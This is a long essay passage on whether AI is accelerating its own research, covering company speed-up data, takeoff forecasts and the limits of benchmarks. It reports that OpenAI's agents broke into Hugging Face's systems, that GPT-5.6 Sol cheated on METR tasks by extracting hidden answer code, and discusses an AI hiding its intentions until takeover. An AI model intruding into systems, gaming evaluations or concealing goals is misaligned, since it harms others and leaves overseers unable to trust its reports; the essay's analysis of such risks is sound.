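| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The tasks with low figures affect the overall pace more than their share of the work suggests. Someone has to build a training run's environment and launch the run before there is anything to monitor, so even excellent monitoring doesn't shorten those steps. As agents take over the easier tasks, the difficult ones take up more of the researchers' time and increasingly determine the pace.

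OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks researchers delegate. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may delegate more of it, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also delegate harder work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and about $2,400 in October. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000. These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, or at least cheap for them to use, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

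OpenAI asked 101 employees in its research division what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its size, six people with agents would match ten without them, so agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. A team that believed agents made it 12 times as productive should be willing to give up far more than 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, but the answers fit a modest speed-up better than a huge one.

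People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that their idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

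### Why the two companies' figures differ

OpenAI tracks its progress with an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Russian article gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. According to dprkay, METR's chart shows Anthropic's recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

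The two companies' indices may not use exactly the same scale. If the scales are close, Anthropic's earlier pace was similar to OpenAI's current pace, and the disagreement is mostly about the past year.

Some of the gap probably comes from the different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, including a period that may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's figure is compared with an Epoch AI figure for the best models in the whole field, which is a harder baseline for any single company to beat. When the analysis of Anthropic's data also included other developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, more than half of the way to OpenAI's figure.

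Anthropic's trend also includes the three unreleased models, the last of which finished training only in September or October. A trend limited to released models would miss any more recent acceleration. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a company that improves mainly at programming will seem to improve faster on an index with many programming tests.

OpenAI also had safety reasons to slow down. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and tightened the rules for running experiments. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so the pause explains little by itself. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved most of the freed computing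 power to other models.

Finally, AI may be helping Anthropic more than the other company. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap this explains, because neither company has published scores for all its internal models on a common set of benchmarks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They base this on evaluations of public models by METR, an independent tester.

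### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

A company can work twice as fast with AI without starting an intelligence explosion. If agents doubled the pace once and then stopped improving, progress would continue at the new speed or gradually slow as ideas became harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises by about 9% for each point gained on Epoch AI's index, below the 15% required for self-sustaining acceleration. If the index rises by 14 points in a year, productivity would multiply by 3.3 at 9% per point, compared with 7 at 15%. AI can therefore help researchers a great deal and still fall well short of the threshold.

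The 9% has the same weakness as Anthropic's polls. If engineers exaggerate their own gains, the return will look higher than it is. But the calculation predates METR's assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though they note that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth of computing power.

They also listed what companies should publish to settle the question. The most useful figures would be how fast the companies' training methods are improving, how their research spending is split between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. METR saw data on much of this at Anthropic, but the public version included little of it.

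Anthropic publishes an automation index that estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates the company's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first 26%, but OpenAI's table suggests it is harder.

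Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work wouldn't directly show how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's interviews suggest that most of the speed-up comes from AI helping people with their share of the work. The work AI does entirely on its own still contributes little, although METR saw signs that it will soon matter more.

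In a sceptical essay from September 2026, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technologist Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures for delegated tasks show a clear rise, but part of it may come from researchers choosing different tasks, so the figures don't fully refute his reading. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic, published after his essay, is harder to reconcile with the idea that little has changed.

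### From twice as fast to a year in ten minutes

In both companies, people take part in every cycle of improvement. In a small 2025 experiment by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine ran the cycle by itself, editing its own software. In each round, it picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, changes that version's code and tests the result on programming problems. It adds new versions that still work to the archive, even some that score worse, because a weak version can later lead to a strong one.

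After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The program found some improvements that human engineers also make, such as better file-editing tools and a way of comparing several solutions before choosing one.

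The loop changed only the harness, while the weights of the language model inside it stayed fixed. The gains therefore came from using an existing model better, and the program couldn't train a more capable model for later rounds to use. A full run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round, even with no model training between rounds.

Anthropic estimates that two years of progress now take one year. To fit one year of progress into ten minutes, research would have to go about 53,000 times as fast as it did before the acceleration, so the pace would have to double almost 15 more times. In ten minutes, the Darwin Gödel Machine would complete about a twenty-fifth of one round.

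## Why do informed forecasters disagree, and how have their predictions fared?

Informed forecasters disagree mainly about what will happen just before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Some expect weaker systems to visibly transform the economy for years beforehand, while others expect little warning. Since 2021, AI has progressed faster than many of them predicted, including some who expected fast progress. This doesn't settle who is right about a sudden jump, because fast progress can still be smooth.

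### Four views of the rise

Robin Hanson expected AI to spread much as industrial technology did. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with gears, steam engines and railways, each of which gave other inventors something to build on. On this view, every AI project depends on tools and ideas from the rest of the economy, so none should get far ahead. Hanson also thought the first human-level machines would be computer copies of human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying.

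The case for gradual change was later taken up by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that if someone can build a powerful machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, which would still have been very useful.

Christiano predicted that world economic output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows 2.8% a year and doubles in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so people would see drastic change before the fastest stage began. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky expects.

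Yudkowsky expects a threshold. In a 2021 written debate with Christiano about the essay, he accepted that every powerful system has forerunners, but denied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

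He gave two more reasons why there might be little economic warning. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for longer than AI needs to go from useful to overwhelming. And an AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would have reason to wait until it could hide them all. He mainly expected that growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds refer to how long an attack by an already very capable system would take, not how long the system took to learn.

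The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that researchers will eventually find a learning algorithm more like the human brain's. He thinks its core is fairly simple, partly because people can learn physics and programming, which evolution never prepared them for. Early versions would do worse than language models, so few people would pay attention. He guesses that once a version did something impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. A small group could do that much work without recursive self-improvement.

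Byrnes's argument, like the calculation about a brain's 10²⁴ FLOP, relies on the fact that a human learner seems to need remarkably little arithmetic. Both have the same gap, since nobody has the learning algorithm. Even if he is right, 30 person-years of work would take ten people three years. Training time would be the main limit only at the bottom of his range.

| Forecaster | What he expects beforehand | What would count against him early |
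|---|---|---|
| Hanson | many organisations improving together | one project far ahead of all others |
| Christiano | years of large and growing economic effects | overwhelmingly powerful AI while the economy still grows at about 3% |
| Yudkowsky | useful but limited systems and ordinary growth | a long period of AI that is almost as general as people, with large but manageable effects |
| Byrnes | language models that stall, and an obscure rival method | language models that can do all AI research |

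The evidence so far fits Hanson's expectation about competition fairly well. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, for instance, Anthropic and Google came close to OpenAI's near-perfect score within about ten weeks. But Hanson also expected change to take decades, and the companies' similar results don't show that progress will be that slow.

### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky raised the difference between chimpanzees and humans in 2008 and returned to it in 2021. Astral Codex Ten describes how the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first step changed little about the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI works the same way, developers might scale up their models a hundredfold several times with modest results, then get enormous results from the next hundredfold increase.

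Even this analogy doesn't suggest a jump within minutes. About seven million years of evolution separate chimpanzees and humans. If the 500 million years since complex animals became common correspond to the history of AI research since the 1950s, those seven million years correspond to about one year. The essay itself calls this comparison very forced.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for a long time. Once such changes began to help with survival, evolution could make large gains easily. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for ways to make their products more useful, so they should find the easy gains early and leave fewer to arrive all at once.

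Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also do physics. Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes, so he argued that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up many subjects at once, and that AI researchers could come across a similar change.

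This shows that a small design change can have very broad effects. It is weaker evidence that such a change would surprise people who were looking for it, as Christiano's reply explains. But his reply is limited, because constant measurement doesn't guarantee smooth progress. Small language models can learn a narrow skill abruptly even though their developers track prediction errors throughout training.

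There were also intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had some language and spread across much of the Old World without developing mathematics. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a proof. Much of the human advantage came from knowledge that accumulated over generations, so better brains didn't produce it immediately. A machine could read that knowledge, but, as with Bostrom's fast reader, developers already use up this gain during training.

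### Would weak self-improvement come first?

Christiano argues that recursive self-improvement does not guarantee a break in the trend, because AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, and AI's contribution rises from 10 units to 50 and then to 100. When AI does half the work, progress is only twice as fast as it would be with people alone. For progress to be thousands of times faster when AI takes over, AI's contribution would have to jump from under 100 units to hundreds of thousands with little time in between. Christiano argued in the debate that if AI could improve itself that much faster than people could, it would have taken over the work earlier.

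Yudkowsky objected that "before" could mean five days instead of five years. A tiny change near the threshold can produce a huge change in the result, as in his nuclear comparison. He pointed out that people took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own thinking to building early AI, which is an instant by evolutionary standards. By analogy, he suggested that mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by a month, or possibly an hour.

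Astral Codex Ten found this unconvincing because an assistant can do part of a researcher's job. In many laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. AI that helps programmers write code already speeds up AI research a little. A sudden rise would require a long stretch in which better AI hardly helped research, followed by an abrupt increase in how much it helped.

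The evidence from 2026 supports Christiano on this point. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and that acceleration began about a year before METR's report. Mediocre self-improvement has therefore lasted much longer than an hour or a month. Yudkowsky could still argue that today's systems lack the deeper generality he has in mind, and that the period should be counted only from when someone finds it. Progress could also still become abrupt after a gradual start, because the acceleration could become self-sustaining.

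### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed in 2021 to look for predictions they disagreed on, but had trouble finding any. Both expected fairly steady progress in the near future. A few months later, they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six difficult problems for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

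In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so he did better on this forecast.

Both men thought an AI was unlikely to reach gold, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Someone who had considered them equally likely to be right should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, moving from 50% to about 67%. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved only from 50% to about 52%. Doubling the odds is useful evidence, but it can't outweigh a strong argument on the other side.

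The medal is also a poor test of their disagreement. It shows that AI became good at mathematics faster than Christiano expected, but not that the improvement was abrupt. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so the winning systems had the kind of slightly weaker predecessors that Christiano predicts.

### How other predictions have fared

In November 2026, Christiano said his most obvious mistake had been to expect slower progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He was more accurate about investment. In the 2021 debate, he expected AI to attract hundreds of billions of dollars or more before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), leading AI companies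 are now deploying more capital, relative to the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

Christiano also thought such heavy investment would make surprises like AlphaGo rarer, because more teams would be working on the intermediate steps. This prediction is harder to judge. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within months, but the test's scoring method exaggerates such gains.

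Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it largely correct up to early 2025, though AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025 and the expected rise in AI-written propaganda didn't happen. The record is impressive for a text written before ChatGPT, but the verdict comes from a volunteer on Kokotajlo's next project. A scenario with many details also lets readers decide which ones matter most.

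That project, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. In its scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has since changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

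In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident in them. Twelve weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic led the group to make a much larger change. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, and this group publishes its changes in both directions. But when a forecast can move by years within months, its current date is a poor guide to what the group will predict next year.

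Several people who expected fast progress still underestimated it in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. In a later post, Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the acceleration now visible in benchmarks and other data.

Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are making the opposite mistake about real work, overestimating what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with company data and finds that AI at OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, measured by the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. He suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to grade them.

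His criticism is fair, but researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate also affect the company data. Christiano cites a benchmark that falls somewhere between an exam and ordinary office work. It consists of paid freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to his figures, reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI did less than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and does about 40% now. So AI is probably improving quickly at longer, less tidy work but still well behind the most aggressive extrapolations.

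### What forecasters expect now

The fastest current forecasts concern the automation of AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as having arrived when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in the group now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

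Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind within three months, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

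The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. It describes an intelligence explosion as compressing years of progress into "months or less" and calls for urgent preparation. Its main calculation starts after AI has fully automated AI research. If the returns to research stay between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress, the pace reaches ten times today's within about a year and a half.

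Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, training runs and other bottlenecks could slow this down, and that gains from AI are not yet large enough for an explosion. Eth and Davidson, who made some of the earlier estimates of the returns, co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't independently confirm those estimates. The paper matters partly because it shows that researchers from rival companies and universities now take the possibility seriously.

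The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, it surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute itself suspects the typical expert is underestimating progress.

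| Forecast | What arrives | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | none stated |
| Christiano, November 2026 | superintelligence | about 1/3 within a year | no slowdown |
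| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | none stated |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | progress ten times as fast | about 1.5 years after full automation | steady returns, no other bottleneck |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of professionals begins, in every mainly non-physical job | median 2050 | it arrives before 2100 |
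| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI at the level in the experts' forecast | median 2047 | it arrives before 2100 |

Researchers are divided too. In interviews published in 2026, 20 of 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at leading companies. Even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI expect them within a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

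None of these forecasts has AI reaching human level, or making years of progress, in minutes. The phrase "months or less" could include minutes, but the paper's calculation gives five weeks for a year of progress. Making that much progress in ten minutes would require a pace about 5,000 times faster. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky came closer by suggesting an hour, but he added that it made little difference to his argument whether it was an hour or a month.

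Christiano's recent forecast is also hard to reconcile with his own test. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and doubled world output within a year soon afterwards, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. He could answer that the economy would take years to absorb the technology, and he had long given a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. But it is no longer very accurate to say that he expects a slow takeoff.

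### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, but nobody knows which events are similar to the arrival of superintelligence. Christiano compares it with the Industrial Revolution, ships and chess programs, which mostly improved gradually, while Yudkowsky compares it with nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the first aeroplane. Surveys of past technologies show that jumps occur, but they don't establish which comparison fits AI. In his lecture, reprinted in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano says that he has no quantitative model or set of comparable cases for the risk of an AI takeover, and that any number expresses someone's subjective opinion.

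Outsiders can't observe when a company would prefer its automated researchers to the world's best human team without AI, because no company will ever have to make that choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter in another way, because a single profession that AI is slow to master could delay the date by years. The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 therefore differ partly because they describe different events. They also reflect real disagreement, since most people who expect automated researchers in 2027 expect AI to master other professions soon afterwards.

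Conditions also make a forecast harder to prove wrong. Lifland and colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown, so if AI companies pause and no superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, their forecast won't have failed. That assumption is legitimate, since a warning may be intended to bring about a pause. But companies already paused some training in 2026, and people could argue for years about whether a pause was large enough to count.

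The institute's date is conditional in a different sense, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Its typical expert gives an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore overstates their confidence.

Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecast, and Patel cites it too. Christiano raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, partly because of the report. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell whether METR's estimate is too high. If it is, all of these forecasts are probably too early.

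The people involved also talk to each other. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, for working with him on large parts of his essay. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. Experts in a small field often know one another, and there is nothing improper about it, but ten similar forecasts may therefore contain much less than ten times the information in one.

Some critics drew different conclusions from the same report. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, describes objections from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They pointed to the missing data and argued that spending on computing power was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the report merely confirmed what the companies had been saying for months, so anyone who changed their mind dramatically in November should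 have done so earlier.

More fundamentally, Yudkowsky's theory is hard to score because a sudden change in society is compatible with smooth growth in AI intelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI's intelligence triples every year. When its effective IQ goes from 5 to 15, the result is an obscure paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Someone who later found the right measure would see a smooth curve. Yudkowsky argues that such curves are of little use in advance because nobody knows where on them the dramatic effects begin. Christiano replied that he was willing to make predictions about jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred, and that Yudkowsky should propose one.

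Both positions are reasonable, but Yudkowsky's is hard to test. It predicts ordinary progress right up to a sudden catastrophe, so ordinary progress can't count in its favour. Such progress is also almost no evidence against the theory unless its supporters give a probability of a jump for each year. If they gave 5% a year and their opponents gave zero, ten years without a jump would have a probability of about 60% on the first view and 100% on the second, which is modest evidence for the opponents.

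## How could a claim of a sudden jump be checked?

Outsiders could check a claim of a sudden jump by testing saved copies of the system from before and after the supposed jump, on new tasks and under identical conditions. A careful assessment takes weeks, which would be far longer than the jump itself. Existing tests also have weaknesses that would matter most if the system really had improved enormously.

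### Too few hard tasks

One such weakness affects METR's time horizon, which many forecasters rely on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, records which of the tasks an AI system completes, and fits a curve to the results:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)**

Here β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the chance is 50% when the task length equals the horizon.

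To locate that point, METR needs many tasks that the system usually completes and many that it usually fails. Its current set has 228 tasks, but only five of them take people 16 hours or more, so one extra success among those five raises the success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a system's true horizon rose from 20 hours to 2,000 overnight, the test would show that the system was very good but not how much it had improved.

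Longer tasks would help, but they take time to prepare. Measuring how long people need for a month-long project means paying several experts to spend about a month on it.

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test software or uses a forbidden method. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

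| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Under the first rule, which METR normally uses, Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. The third rule gives a horizon at least 24 times as long. At the seven-month doubling time METR originally measured, a 24-fold increase would take more than two and a half years, though less at the faster pace of recent years.

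None of the rules is right for every purpose. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This approach was sensible for an ordinary release, but relying on the trend to check for a sudden jump would be circular, because a jump is a break from the trend.

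### Faulty questions and known answers

A test can also contain bad questions, or questions whose answers were in the training data. In 2026, OpenAI audited two software-repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Pro, for these flaws. In SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

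The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so about 16% of the whole set is known to be faulty. A system that solved every problem properly might therefore score only about 84%. A higher score could be a sign that the system passed the faulty tests by reproducing solutions it had seen.

Experts, too, can mistake an existing answer for a new one. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching rather than at mathematics.

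The organisers of First Proof, a mathematics challenge held in early 2026, tried to prevent this by choosing ten research questions and encrypting the answers until AI developers had made their attempts. Grading was still difficult. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers decrypted the answers, and that proper checking would take days. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

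### What 16 out of 20 can show

If a system completes 16 of 20 tasks, its success rate on the test is 80%, but its true rate, measured over thousands of similar tasks, could be quite different. A system with a true rate of 56% would complete 16 or more about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 94% would complete 16 or fewer about as often. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 56% to 94%, a range called the 95% confidence interval.

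If skilled people complete 75% of such tasks, the system could be clearly worse or clearly better than they are. With 160 successes in 200 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 74% to 85%.

Trying 120 different tasks once each provides much more information than trying 20 tasks six times each. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third, so repeating those tasks adds little information.

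Reporting only the best of several results is also misleading. If a company tests 20 versions of a system on 20 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 60%, there is about a 65% chance that at least one version completes 16 or more tasks. An announcement that mentions only that version would make it look much better than it is.

### Hours to produce, weeks to check

METR's usual evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which would take around a day if nothing went wrong. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people must review suspected cheating. A system that improved in ten-minute rounds could complete about 2,000 rounds in two weeks.

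Mathematics is a useful test of how far people can close this gap, because a proof is either correct or not. A computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from fixed rules.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than a day after publication. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

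Checking the rest has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant. He expected mathematicians to need time to accept the results, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that more than seven weeks after the release, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

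Even a valid Lean proof may not prove what its publisher claims. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. Four weeks after publication, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

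In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on firm foundations, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the problem's official statement explicitly excludes this kind of proof unless it also establishes further properties, which OpenAI's doesn't. This objection concerns what the proof establishes, so a computer check of its steps can't answer it.

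### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

A much faster check followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a large public library of mathematics written in Lean.)

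The communities checked that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled without errors, that it proved exactly that statement, and that independent programs accepted the proof. One of these programs took about 28 minutes and another about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland published a detailed log of his own checks. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some extra checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors.

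The check was so fast because most of the preparation was already done. Mathlib contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined its wording. The four criteria came from a blog post published eight days before the announcement. By contrast, there is no agreed formal statement of "human-level intelligence", and no program that can check whether a system has it.

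Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete account that people could read. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that no human fully understood the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

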